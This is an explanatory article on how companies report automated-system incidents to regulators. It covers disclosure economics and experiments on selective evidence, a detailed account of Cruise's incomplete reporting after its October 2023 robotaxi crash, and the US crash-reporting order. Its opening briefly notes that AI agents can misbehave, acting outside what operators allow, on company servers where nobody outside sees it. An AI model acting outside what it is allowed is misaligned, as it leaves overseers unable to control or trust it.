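# Incident Disclosure to Regulators by Companies that Deploy Automated Systems, and the Problem of Selective Evidence

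## How incident reports can be accurate and still mislead

In incident reporting, a company tells a public authority about something that went wrong with a product or service it runs. An *incident* here is an event in which a system caused harm or acted outside what its operator intended or allowed. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. When the system is automated, the company usually holds the only full record, such as a vehicle's video and sensor data, a medical device's logs, or an AI developer's internal messages. Police and bystanders see part of some incidents, but they rarely see what the software registered in the seconds before. When an AI agent misbehaves on a company's own servers, there may be no bystanders.

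Who reports to whom depends on the industry. In the United States, companies that run driverless cars or sell cars with driver assistance report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. Makers of medical devices report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration. Aircraft operators notify the National Transportation Safety Board, whose own investigators collect the evidence. The duties are newer for the largest AI models. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report what their laws call critical safety incidents, and the European Union's AI Act has its own category of serious incident. The duty can fall on the developer or on the *deployer*, the company that puts an automated system to use, though they are often the same company.

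Every incident disclosure rule has a *reporting trigger*, the condition that makes an incident reportable, such as an injury or the firing of an airbag. When an incident meets it, the company writes the report from records that only it can search. Leaving things out of the report is much safer for the company than lying, which a single surviving file can expose. *Selective evidence* is true material that a company has chosen or withheld so that the report as a whole misleads, and a law against false statements does not cover it.

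### Coverage, content and timeliness

A set of incident reports can fall short in three respects. *Coverage* is the share of reportable incidents that companies report. *Content* is how much of what the company knows about an incident reaches the regulator, and how much of that reaches the public. *Timeliness* is how soon the report arrives after the company learns of the incident. A *complete record* is good in all three respects, but a record can easily be good in one and poor in another. A company might report every crash within a day but write only two lines about each, or write one exhaustive report and leave nine other crashes unreported.

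Suppose a driverless van brakes too late and knocks down a cyclist, and its software had already mistaken two other cyclists for road signs that morning. Without writing one false sentence, the company could do any of the following:

- Read the trigger narrowly. The rule covers crashes with the automated system switched on, the system handed control to a human a second before impact, and so the company files nothing.
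- Send authentic video that starts or stops at a convenient moment. What regulators saw of the video became the central dispute after a robotaxi run by the company Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023.
- Leave out the two earlier mistakes, because no box on the form asks about them.
- Give the regulator the full *crash narrative*, the free-text account of what happened, but have it blacked out in the public version as *confidential business information*, the legal ground on which a company can ask a US agency to keep parts of a report from the public. Tesla's crash reports are the best-known case.
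- File months late, after the regulator has already decided whether the vans may stay on the road.
- Investigate only certain dates, and report truthfully what turned up in them. The choice of dates matters in the case of OpenAI and the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

An investigation limited to chosen dates is probably the hardest of these to catch. It reduces both coverage and content, and the company can truthfully say that it knows of nothing more.

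### Why silence should count against a company

Economists have studied a simplified version of this problem since the early 1980s, and they first concluded that companies will volunteer bad news because silence looks worse. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the idea with a seller who knows how many apples are in a box, from 0 to 100. He may not lie about the number, but he may say as little as he likes. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer assumes that the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six. Because buyers assume the worst that the seller's words allow, the seller does best to state the true number.

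Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called games of persuasion, and one of his examples was a regulated firm facing its regulator. The same reasoning applies to incidents. Suppose the harm in an incident is scored from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the company has footage that shows the true figure but wants the regulator to believe the harm was low. If only companies with harm below 0.1 showed their footage, the rest would average 0.55, so every company between 0.1 and 0.55 would do better by showing theirs. Once they did, the remaining companies would average 0.775, so more of them would show their footage, and so on until only a company with the worst possible harm had nothing to gain by doing so. Economists call this unravelling.

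When laws that force sellers to disclose were attracting much interest, Grossman asked what they add to a law against lying. If unravelling works, they add nothing, and a regulator of automated systems would need only to punish false statements and distrust companies that stay silent.

Milgrom acknowledged that his argument holds only if the decision-maker can detect any withholding. In his model, the buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know", but regulators can seldom do this. Milgrom suggested modeling concealment by making the amount of evidence random and impossible to verify, but he did not develop the idea.

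### What changes when the footage may not exist

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt the firm's future earnings. His best-known answer is that outsiders cannot tell whether a manager has anything to disclose. When a company produces no footage of an incident, for example, a regulator may not be able to tell whether the camera failed, the vehicle overwrote the file, or the company is withholding it.

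Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the general equation for a firm that wants to look valuable. The version for a company that wants an incident to look mild runs as follows. With probability p the company has no footage, and cannot prove that it has none. With probability 1 − p it has footage, and shows it only if the harm lies below some cut-off t. A regulator who sees nothing has to average over both possibilities. Where footage never existed, the harm averages 1/2. Where the company is hiding footage, the harm lies somewhere between t and 1. The regulator's best estimate after silence is therefore

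[p/2 + (1 − p)(1 − t²)/2] ÷ [p + (1 − p)(1 − t)]

The right-hand bracket is the chance of silence, and the left-hand bracket is the harm added up over the silent cases. A company whose harm is exactly t must gain nothing either way from showing or hiding, so this estimate has to equal t. Rearranging gives

t − (1 − p)t²/2 = 1/2

and the solution is t = 1/(1 + √p).

| Chance that no footage exists (p) | Cut-off (t) | Share of footage the company hides | Share of silences that are concealment |
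|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% | no silences |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 9% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 0.82 | 18% | 78% |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 31% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 41% | 29% |

If footage always exists, the company shows all of it, as Grossman and Milgrom argued. If footage is missing for one incident in five, the company hides the worst 31% of the footage it has. When the regulator sees no footage, it estimates the harm at 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. That estimate is too high for companies whose cameras really did fail, where incidents average 0.5, and too low for companies hiding footage, where they average about 0.85.

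Because the hidden share depends on the square root of p, the fraction of incidents in which footage is truly missing, even a small p lets a company hide many incidents. If footage is truly missing in one incident out of a hundred, the company has enough of an excuse to hide the worst 9%. A *preservation duty*, a rule that a company must keep specified data after an incident, reduces p, but the hidden share falls more slowly than p does. Cutting p from 20% to 5% lowers the hidden share from 31% to 18%.

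The model assumes that the regulator knows p and how harm is distributed. It also assumes that the company has a single piece of evidence, cannot doctor it, and faces no penalty if it comes to light later. Most importantly, it assumes the regulator knows that an incident happened. If nobody outside the company has heard of the incident, nobody can infer anything from the company's silence, and the company can hide mild cases as easily as severe ones. The model therefore applies to content, where a regulator already has a crash on file and asks for the video, but not to coverage.

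Unravelling can also stop when the firm certainly has the information but would lose something by releasing it, such as a trade secret. Smith traces this case to a 1983 paper by Verrecchia. In the example above, if disclosure brings a loss of 0.1, measured on the same scale as the harm, the company hides the worst 20% even though footage always exists. Smith thinks such losses are the more likely explanation for withholding wherever managers clearly hold the information, and cites firms that redact contracts in their securities filings. Redacted crash reports look like the same situation, since the company clearly has the narrative, but an outsider cannot tell from the redaction whether releasing it would really have caused a loss.

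Whistle-blowers and journalists will expose some selective reports, but the prospect of exposure does not reliably make companies more forthcoming. Schaefer (2022) added leaks to a model of Dye's type and found two opposing effects. When leaks are more likely, bad news is harder to hide. But if leaks are common and none has appeared, silence looks more innocent, which makes it more attractive to a manager with bad news. The prospect of a leak also has less effect on managers who care about the long-run share price, because they can wait and come forward after the leak.

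### Whether people are sceptical enough

Dye's regulator reasons correctly from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested in the laboratory whether people do. In their game, a sender chooses whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then acts. The experimenters also asked senders and receivers what they believed about each other. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A regulator mostly lacks that feedback, because nobody later reveals what a company left out.

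Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, measured this weakness and then examined a different one. They recruited 414 students at Columbia and New York University to play a game between a sender and a receiver. The sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow and saw N balls drawn from it, each marked with a letter from A to D. A red urn held 45% A balls and 10% D balls, while a yellow urn held 10% A balls and 45% D balls. The sender could show the receiver up to K of the drawn balls. The receiver then guessed how likely the urn was to be red, on a scale equivalent to 0 to 100. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, regardless of the urn's actual color, and receivers earned more when the guess was more accurate.

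When the sender has one ball and can show or hide it, the game is close to the one Jin and colleagues ran. In theory, only senders with a D ball should ever hide it, so senders should have shown the ball at least 78% of the time, but they did so only 66% of the time. Receivers guessed about 10 points too high when they saw nothing, compared with 5 points when they saw the ball.

When senders instead had 10 or 50 balls and could show one, they almost always showed a ball, and they chose the best one, as Milgrom had predicted for an audience that can take in only a few items out of many. Receivers again guessed 10 to 12 points too high. The correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess was 0.59 when senders had only three balls and could show all three, but 0.15 when they had 50 and could show three.

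The participants who guessed the urn's colour were students earning about $30, not regulators. But they had two advantages that regulators lack: they knew exactly how many balls the sender had to choose from, and they learned the truth after each of the 30 rounds. Some senders were also more scrupulous than a profit-seeking company might be. In the one-ball game, the experimenters classed 18% of senders as averse to deception because these senders held back good balls when the urn was yellow.

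The result on selection matters more for the design of reporting rules than the result on silence. A rule that requires the sender to submit a fixed number of items does almost nothing when there are plenty to choose from, since the sender submits the flattering ones. Farina and colleagues suggest requiring more items or specifying which ones. Requiring three balls instead of one raised the correlation from 0.26 to 0.62 when senders had 10 balls, but brought no gain when they had 50. A company with a fleet of vehicles or millions of lines of agent logs is surely closer to 50 than to 10, so a regulator should not expect much from requesting somewhat more evidence if the company still chooses it. Specifying the items, such as every camera view from one minute before impact to ten minutes after, removes that choice. Farina and colleagues warn that narrowing the choice can also lose information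 in some settings, because a poor item reveals more when the sender picked it as the best of many than when the sender had few to pick from.

### Measuring coverage with a second source

None of these experiments helps with incidents the regulator has never heard of. For those, the regulator needs a *second source*, a record of incidents that the reporting company does not control, such as police files, court evidence or a victim's own logs. The regulator can then compare the two lists to estimate how many incidents appear on neither. This method is called capture–recapture, after its use in counting wild animals.

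Say a company lists 80 incidents, outsiders list 50, and 40 are on both lists. The company reported 40 of the 50 incidents that outsiders found, or 80%. If it reported the incidents that outsiders missed at the same rate, its 80 incidents are 80% of the total, which is 80 × 50 / 40 = 100. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* estimates unreported deaths directly by multiplying the number of cases found only on one list by the number found only on the other, then dividing by the number on both. Here, that gives 40 × 10 / 40 = 10 incidents on neither list, and again a total of 100.

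Injury researchers use the method on a large scale. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* compared two registers, one with 70,063 injuries and the other with 44,075. The registers shared 31,189 injuries and together contained 82,949 different ones. The researchers estimated that about 13,500 more were in neither register, after adjusting for sex, age and country of birth. Without those adjustments, the formula would give about 16,000. Under-reporting was 50% higher among workers in precarious jobs than among those in standard ones. This is a reason to distrust a single average, since a company could have 80% coverage overall and far less for the kind of incident that matters most.

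This arithmetic assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one does not change an incident's chance of being on the other. According to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a Norwegian study of deaths at work, nobody can test this assumption directly. The study gives an example of how it can fail: if the police and the labour inspectorate already know about a death, the examining doctor is more likely to hear of it too and certify it as work-related. This kind of dependence makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

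Automated vehicles almost certainly have the same problem. An ambulance at the scene makes a police file more likely, and it also makes the crash harder for the company to leave out. If the earlier example also included 50 incidents that no outsider could have seen and that the company chose not to list, the counts of 80, 50 and 40 would not change. The estimate would still be 100 incidents and 80% coverage, but the true figures would be 150 incidents and 53%.

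The estimated total can also be too high. This happens if the outsiders are journalists who look for crashes that a company failed to report, because the overlap will then be unusually small. For police files and hospital records, though, it seems safest to treat the coverage figure as an upper limit.

Choosing the lists carefully can reduce the problem. In the Philippine study, two of the official registers depended heavily on each other, so the researchers merged them and compared the result with church records. By the same logic, a news archive built from a company's press releases is not an independent source on that company's incidents. For incidents that never leave a developer's own servers, the outsiders' list may be empty, and an estimate is impossible without overlap between the lists.

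## Cruise and the San Francisco crash of October 2023

Cruise, which was about 79% owned by General Motors (GM), ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman who had entered a crosswalk at 5th and Market Streets against a red light. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise robotaxi, and the driver fled. The robotaxi began braking a quarter of a second before it struck her at nearly 19 mph. It stopped, then started moving again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

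The car moved the second time because of a safety feature meant for minor collisions, which made Cruise's cars pull over to clear the road. Cruise later explained that the software had classified this crash as a side impact, which called for pulling over, rather than a frontal one, which would have triggered an emergency stop. The car could have gone on for up to 100 feet. It stopped after 20 because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, which the software mistook for a faulty wheel-speed sensor.

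Most of what outsiders know about the company's next three weeks comes from an inquiry by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise (2024) published the firm's report and filed it with a state regulator. The software engineer Dan Luu wrote detailed notes on the report, including its hour-by-hour timeline.

### What Cruise knew by the morning

A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin two or three car lengths from where the robotaxi had stopped. He took photos, which were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. At 3:45 a.m. Cruise's director of systems integrity, an engineer, worked out from remote-assistance data that the car had driven on after the impact, and told an internal channel of 77 employees. The dragging came up at a 6 a.m. crisis meeting attended by more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45.

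By then Cruise had six versions of the video.

| Length | Ready | Where it ends | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 9:29 p.m. | Just after the robotaxi's impact | Remote-assistance staff |
| 14 seconds | 9:32 p.m. | Before the car pulls over | Police, on the night |
| 21 seconds | 10:04 p.m. | Same footage, slowed down | Journalists |
| 4 seconds | 1:06 a.m. | The Nissan hits the woman | No sign that any agency did |
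| 45 seconds | 2:14 a.m. | After the dragging | Several agencies, in whole or in part |
| 12 seconds | 3:21 a.m. | The woman lands in front of the robotaxi | Probably no agency |

The 45-second video was the only one that showed the dragging, and Cruise's system alerted nobody to it until 6:28 a.m.

Cruise made the shorter clips because its executives panicked about early news stories that blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. They wanted proof that a human driver had started the crash. The chief executive had the four-second clip made to show only the Nissan's impact. Two government affairs employees objected to showing regulators so little, and the teams preparing to brief the agencies chose the 45-second version.

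Cruise treated journalists worse, giving them a false statement as well as selective video evidence. Shortly after midnight, before the communications staff knew about the dragging, they drafted a statement for reporters saying that the car came to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman. At the 6:45 meeting the leadership decided not to correct the public account. Staff went on giving reporters the statement and the 21-second video well into the afternoon, although senior communications staff knew by the morning of 3 October that the statement was false. CNBC and ABC News published versions of it. Cruise stopped using the statement only on 13 October, after a company lawyer objected.

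### Four briefings and a phone call

Cruise began contacting the agencies about three hours after the crash. It had much the same plan for each briefing on 3 October. Staff would give an overview, the engineer would play the 45-second video, and they would wait for questions. They would not mention the dragging unless asked. The engineer was sharing his screen from home over a bad connection.

At 10:05 a.m. the mayor's transport adviser watched the video twice, with interruptions. The Cruise executive on the call recalled that the adviser noticed the car moving again but did not ask about the dragging. The executive said she had not known about it either.

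Six officials from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) joined a call with Cruise at 10:30. Cruise's deputy general counsel had told colleagues beforehand that the car's movement was the "biggest issue", and they had prepared an answer about it. The video kept freezing or blanking out during the call. At least two participants recalled that on one run the engineer paused it at the impact to take questions and did not resume it. Nobody from Cruise described the missing part, and someone later marked the prepared answer "[Not discussed]". NHTSA learned of the dragging from the full video, which it received at 1:40 p.m.

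When Cruise offered NHTSA the briefing that morning, an official replied with a list of topics to cover, including how the car's controls had behaved "following impact". One of Cruise's federal affairs directors later defended the briefing by saying that NHTSA could have asked questions, even though the agency had asked this one in advance.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued Cruise's driverless permits, had its briefing at 11:30, with the California Highway Patrol attending. The DMV still maintains that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, but nearly all the Cruise staff present say that the engineer played the 45-second version. Some of them could not say whether the officials had been able to see the dragging, and one Cruise employee agreed with the DMV. The meeting agenda linked to the 12-second clip, but the engineer reported that his media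 player's history listed only the 45-second file. A forensic check of his computer was inconclusive.

Ten days later a DMV official looked at a different Cruise video and asked what had happened to the nine-camera view from the first meeting. This question is only weak evidence for Cruise's side because, according to Luu's notes, the 12-second and 14-second versions also had nine camera views.

Quinn Emanuel thought it more likely that Cruise had played, or tried to play, the full video, but considered the question irrelevant because nobody told the DMV in words that the car had dragged someone. At most, the engineer mentioned that the car had gone into a "minimal risk condition", the regulatory term for a controlled stop. Soon after the meeting, the deputy general counsel wrote to a colleague that her bigger concern was that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved". She may have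 been worried rather than pleased, but she knew by early afternoon that the briefings had not conveyed the main fact, and no one at Cruise called the regulators back.

At about 12:30 p.m., a Cruise manager phoned an analyst at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger services. He used approved talking points that left out the dragging. He says he offered to show her the video and she declined, and internal messages from before the dispute support his account. In a sworn declaration, which the CPUC (2023) attached to a later order, she denied this and said he told her the car had "immediately stopped" after the collision. That is close to the false account Cruise was giving reporters. If she is right, he did more than omit the dragging. Quinn Emanuel discussed her denial about the video but not the "immediately stopped" remark, and it did not interview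 her.

The last briefing, at 3:30 p.m., was for San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department, and this time the connection held. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and the engineer replayed the video up to six times. When an official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, Cruise's staff said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees on the call were watching the full video for the first time, and one compared the car's second movement to a "jolt of lightning".

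The approach worked once, when the video was clear and a viewer asked about it. A frozen video is an innocent explanation for missing footage, and the officials at the earlier meetings do not seem to have taken the gap as a sign that something was wrong.

### How the DMV and the CPUC found out

On 4 October the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors told a Forbes reporter that the robotaxi had dragged the woman 20 feet or more. City officials had watched the full video the day before, so they may have been his source, though nobody has established that. Cruise chose not to respond to the reporter, and Forbes published the story on 6 October.

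The DMV says it learned of the movement from another government agency. On 10 October it asked for footage from all nine cameras, starting 60 seconds before contact and ending when police told Cruise's remote operator to disable the car. Despite this specific request, on 13 October Cruise showed a nine-minute compilation from six cameras, without the low front views that showed the impact and the pull-over most clearly. DMV officials suspected that part of the footage was missing and insisted on the 45-second video, which Cruise uploaded the same day. Three days later they accused the company of misleading them.

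The CPUC requested information, including video, on 5 October and set a deadline of 19 October. Cruise answered on the due date, as was its standard practice. Its written answer described the car pulling out of its lane but did not mention the woman underneath, although the attached video showed her. Dilgassa (2023), a second CPUC analyst, swore that no one had offered her footage before then.

### The written reports

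A federal order required Cruise to file a crash report with NHTSA within a day and an update at ten days. The form calls for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise left the drafting to a paralegal, who said he did not know that the robotaxi had dragged the woman. The deputy general counsel and the communications director approved his draft. Colleagues changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian" and deleted a remark that the robotaxi was undamaged. The narrative ended with the robotaxi braking and making contact, the Nissan driving off and an ambulance taking the woman away. It did not mention the dragging. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October, about an hour after sending NHTSA a video that contradicted the impression the narrative gave.

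For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates, and in particular how the pedestrian was. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning that he had no medical news. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions, and Cruise told NHTSA on 11 October that there was nothing new, although Forbes had already reported the dragging. Cruise first included the dragging in a written report on 3 November, at GM's urging. One of Cruise's lawyers still thought the report unnecessary because a forthcoming recall notice would include the same information.

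Some employees said they had understood the narrative to cover only the collision itself. Quinn Emanuel could not reconcile that reading with the form's wording, and neither could the employee who had set up Cruise's reporting system, who was on holiday that week. Cruise reported the crash promptly, so both early reports were good on coverage and timeliness, but they failed on content.

NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the 2024 settlement over these reports, adds that Cruise reviewed its earlier filings and found four more that needed details about what its system had done. All four concerned low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The October omission therefore looks more like part of a habit of writing reports with too little detail than a one-off decision.

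### The Quinn Emanuel inquiry

Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel the day after the DMV suspended its permits. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. It concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, and it blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. It called the idea that the video would "speak for itself" fundamentally flawed. In its view, a company that knows a material fact has to state it whether or not the regulator asks, and senior lawyers should have done this instead of leaving it to an engineer with a bad internet connection.

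The firm's main argument on intent was that hiding the video from the DMV would have made no sense when Cruise was sending it to NHTSA and playing it to the city on the same day. This is a good argument against a plan to suppress the footage, but a weaker one against the possibility that Cruise simply hoped nobody would notice. The firm heard second-hand accounts of an employee saying after the DMV meeting that "we dodged a bullet". It accepted that two senior employees may have been relieved, but held that their relief did not prove prior intent.

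The inquiry also had gaps. The firm interviewed no regulators, so it heard mainly one side's account of the disputed meetings. It did not speak to four contractors who had been at the scene, some of whom had lost their jobs in Cruise's December layoffs. It could not tell which employees had looked at the photos in the incident database.

Cruise and GM were joint clients of Quinn Emanuel and were paying for its work. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but reported none of GM's, and almost nothing of what passed between the two companies. The reader learns that GM pressed for the fuller November report, but not who at GM did so or what they said. Smith also objected that Cruise had redacted even the number of cameras on the car from the technical appendix. He was less interested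 in the disputed briefings than in Cruise's press statements. He thought it clear that these had misled the public and that at some point this became intentional.

The report contains so many embarrassing messages that it is hard to call it a whitewash. But Cruise commissioned the report on itself, and the CPUC ended up depending on it. SFist (2024) reported that San Francisco's transport agency asked for an independent investigation and the commission refused.

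Press coverage oversimplified much of this. Luu read five news stories about the report and suspected that four were written by people who had not read it. He thought Cruise came out both better and worse in the original than in the articles. Later coverage partly supports him. CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty* presented the DMV's version of the disputed video as fact, and its headline said GM must pay a fine that NHTSA imposed only on Cruise. Engadget's *GM's Cruise fined $1.5 million for omitting details* said executives played the video, although one of Quinn Emanuel's criticisms was that this was left to an engineer. Fortune (2024) reported that the DMV had revoked Cruise's licence, though the DMV had suspended it. In Cruise's favour, NHTSA had the full video before it received the incomplete report, which a reader of the news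 stories could easily miss.

### The penalties, and the end of the robotaxi business

| Date | Authority | Penalty | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV | Suspension of driverless permits | Danger to the public from the cars, and the failure to disclose the pull-over on 3 October (state vehicle regulations, section 227.42) |
| 20 June 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 | Withholding information for 15 days, at $7,500 a day (Public Utilities Code, section 5378(b)) |
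| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million | Omissions from the one-day and ten-day reports (federal Safety Act) |
| 14 November 2024 | US Attorney, Northern District of California | $500,000 | Providing a false record to influence a federal investigation |

The suspension did by far the most damage. In California, Cruise could still test cars with a human at the wheel, but it could not carry passengers without one. Within days it paused driverless operations everywhere, and in November it recalled all 950 of its cars to change their software. The chief executive left, and in December the company cut about a quarter of its workforce.

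The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be sanctioned for providing incomplete information and making misleading public comments. The second charge concerned a blog post in which Cruise claimed it had proactively shared information, including the full video. Cruise offered to pay $75,000, then raised its offer to $112,500 after the judge asked why it should not pay that amount. Claims Journal (2024) described this as the maximum the commission could impose. Cruise also agreed to send the commission collision reports in future. The penalty was for the company's silence over the 15 days to 19 October, even though commission staff could have read about the dragging in Forbes on 6 October.

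NHTSA's settlement also requires Cruise to submit a plan to improve its crash reporting, and to report every 90 days on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations. The settlement has a base term of two years.

The criminal case is the hardest to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding, in a report Cruise had published ten months earlier, that intent was unproven. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* states that Cruise accepted responsibility for the charge, which includes intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. It did so in a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but hold off pursuing it while the company keeps to agreed terms. Cruise's own summary had put the lawyers' finding more narrowly than they did, applying it to the oral briefings of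 3 October, while the criminal charge was about the written report. The finding and the charge are therefore just about compatible. A company also has strong reasons to settle a criminal charge, and no court tested this one. But Cruise can no longer say that nobody has shown intent, because it conceded the point.

Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating itself thoroughly and making the findings public. Courthouse News attributed the fairly light punishment to this cooperation.

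The three fines come to about $2.1 million. According to SFist, Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million. In December 2024, less than a month after the agreement with prosecutors, GM said it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work and fold the company into its own driver-assistance efforts. GM cited the cost of building up the business and growing competition.

### Whether any rule required the video

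None of the reporting rules that Quinn Emanuel described required Cruise to provide footage without being asked. NHTSA got the video because an official emailed a request. The DMV got it by sending a letter and then rejecting what Cruise first showed it, and the CPUC got it through a formal request with a two-week deadline. The federal form did require a written account, and the one Cruise submitted was incomplete.

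The DMV could impose the strongest sanction, but it was in the weakest position to learn about the crash. One of its crash forms collects only insurance details. Another has space for a narrative, but Cruise concluded that this form applied only to cars on a testing permit, and the car that hit the woman was running on a deployment permit. Under that interpretation, the department received less written information about a car cleared for public service than about one still being tested. Cruise had given the department only a briefing and an email sent that morning, and neither mentioned the dragging.

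The police had the best chance of discovering that the car had dragged the pedestrian, because they had the car. Instead of impounding it, they let Cruise take it away in exchange for a copy of the 14-second video. Nobody on either side seems to have realised that the clip ended before the dragging.

If no agency had obtained the longer video, the official account would probably have continued to end at the first impact for some time. Cruise corrected its written report only after it had lost its permits. But one Cruise engineer warned colleagues that anyone could work out that the car had travelled about seven metres by comparing the company's early footage with bystanders' videos of the car's final position. The woman's lawyers would very likely have obtained the full video too, but perhaps not for months.

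On the afternoon of 3 October, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, and the chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it. The DMV's director was at Cruise's offices that day for a meeting, arranged before the crash, about expanding the fleet in San Francisco.

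## The US federal order on reporting automated-vehicle crashes

Cruise had to send NHTSA its written crash reports under Standing General Order 2021-01, which the agency first issued in June 2021. Until then NHTSA had relied largely on its early-warning rules, which require vehicle manufacturers to report quarterly on deaths, injuries and other possible signs of a defect. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that those rules were poorly suited to automated driving because a manufacturer need not report a death unless somebody has already claimed or alleged a defect, small manufacturers need not report injuries, and the reports do not show whether a car had any automation.

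The early-warning rules also relied on manufacturers to count their own claims properly, and Honda failed to do so for eleven years. In November 2014 it told NHTSA that an outside review it had commissioned found 1,729 claims and notices about deaths and injuries missing from its reports since 2003. Honda blamed data-entry and coding errors, along with too narrow a reading of what counted as a written claim. It had noticed a problem in 2011 but took about three years to act. In a settlement at the end of 2014, Honda agreed to pay $70 million, half of it for these omissions. NHTSA would have needed another list of claims, such as court filings, to measure the gap independently, because a quarterly total that is too low looks like any other total.

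### Who must report, and when

The Safety Act, the main federal law on vehicle defects, lets NHTSA order "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions". The agency can therefore create a reporting duty without writing a regulation, but the duty binds only the companies it names and serves with the order. According to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), the agency first served 108 companies, including carmakers, software firms and ride-hailing companies. NHTSA's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026) puts the number at 106.

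The order treats two kinds of technology differently. Driver assistance (Level 2) can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human has to watch the road throughout. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) does all of the driving, at least in some conditions. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, which means they need no human driver within a limited area.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, requires a company to report a crash on a US public road if the automated system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. With the 30-second window, a company cannot leave out a crash on the ground that the software handed control to a human a second before impact. NHTSA says the window allows for the time a handover takes and for drivers who are confused about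 which mode the car is in. Carmakers want to cut it to five seconds, as in the European rules. At 65 mph, a car travels about 480 feet in five seconds and more than half a mile in 30.

"Crash" has a broad definition, but it does require a physical impact. The automated vehicle need not touch anything itself. If it brakes for no reason and the two cars behind it collide, its maker has to report that. The deadline then depends on the technology and the damage:

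| What happened | Automated driving system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 5 days | 5 days |
| A tow-away, with none of the above | 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage, $1,000 or less, where the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle | 15th of the next month | No report |
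| Only property damage, $1,000 or less, where another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

All these deadlines run from the day the company has *notice* of the crash, which can be weeks after the crash. Notice can come from the vehicle's own data, a complaint, a lawsuit or a news story, and the company has to report even if it has not verified the facts. It does not have to search for crashes, however, and according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, it does not have to gather more details after filing a first report. If it learns something new about a five-day case, it must file an update by the 15th of the next month, but only if the new information affects one of nine fields on the form, such as the severity of the injuries or the narrative.

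A late, incomplete or false report can cost a company up to $27,874 a day in penalties, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. One missing report would take almost 14 years to reach that maximum, so the cap matters only to a company that fails to file many reports.

NHTSA publishes the reports every month as spreadsheets, mostly as the companies wrote them. It removes personal information, the day of the crash and the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number. A company can claim that three fields are confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. In the narrative, the company brackets the text it wants withheld, and NHTSA keeps that text from the public until its chief counsel has ruled on the claim.

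### What changed in June 2025

The Third Amendment took effect on 16 June 2025. Mayer Brown's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2025) describes it as one of the first actions under a federal policy to speed up the commercial use of automated vehicles, though the government listed the amendment under the policy's safety principle rather than its principle of removing regulatory barriers.

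| | Before | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital trip, or a crash involving a pedestrian or cyclist | Report in 1 day, update at 10 days | Report in 5 days, update only if there is news |
| Tow-away with driver assistance on | Report in 5 days | No report unless another trigger applies |
| Minor crash of an automated driving system | Monthly report of every crash | Monthly report, except of the mildest cases in which another vehicle hit it |
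| Several companies responsible for one vehicle | Each reports | One reports, unless another has materially different information |
| No crashes in a month | Report saying so | Nothing |

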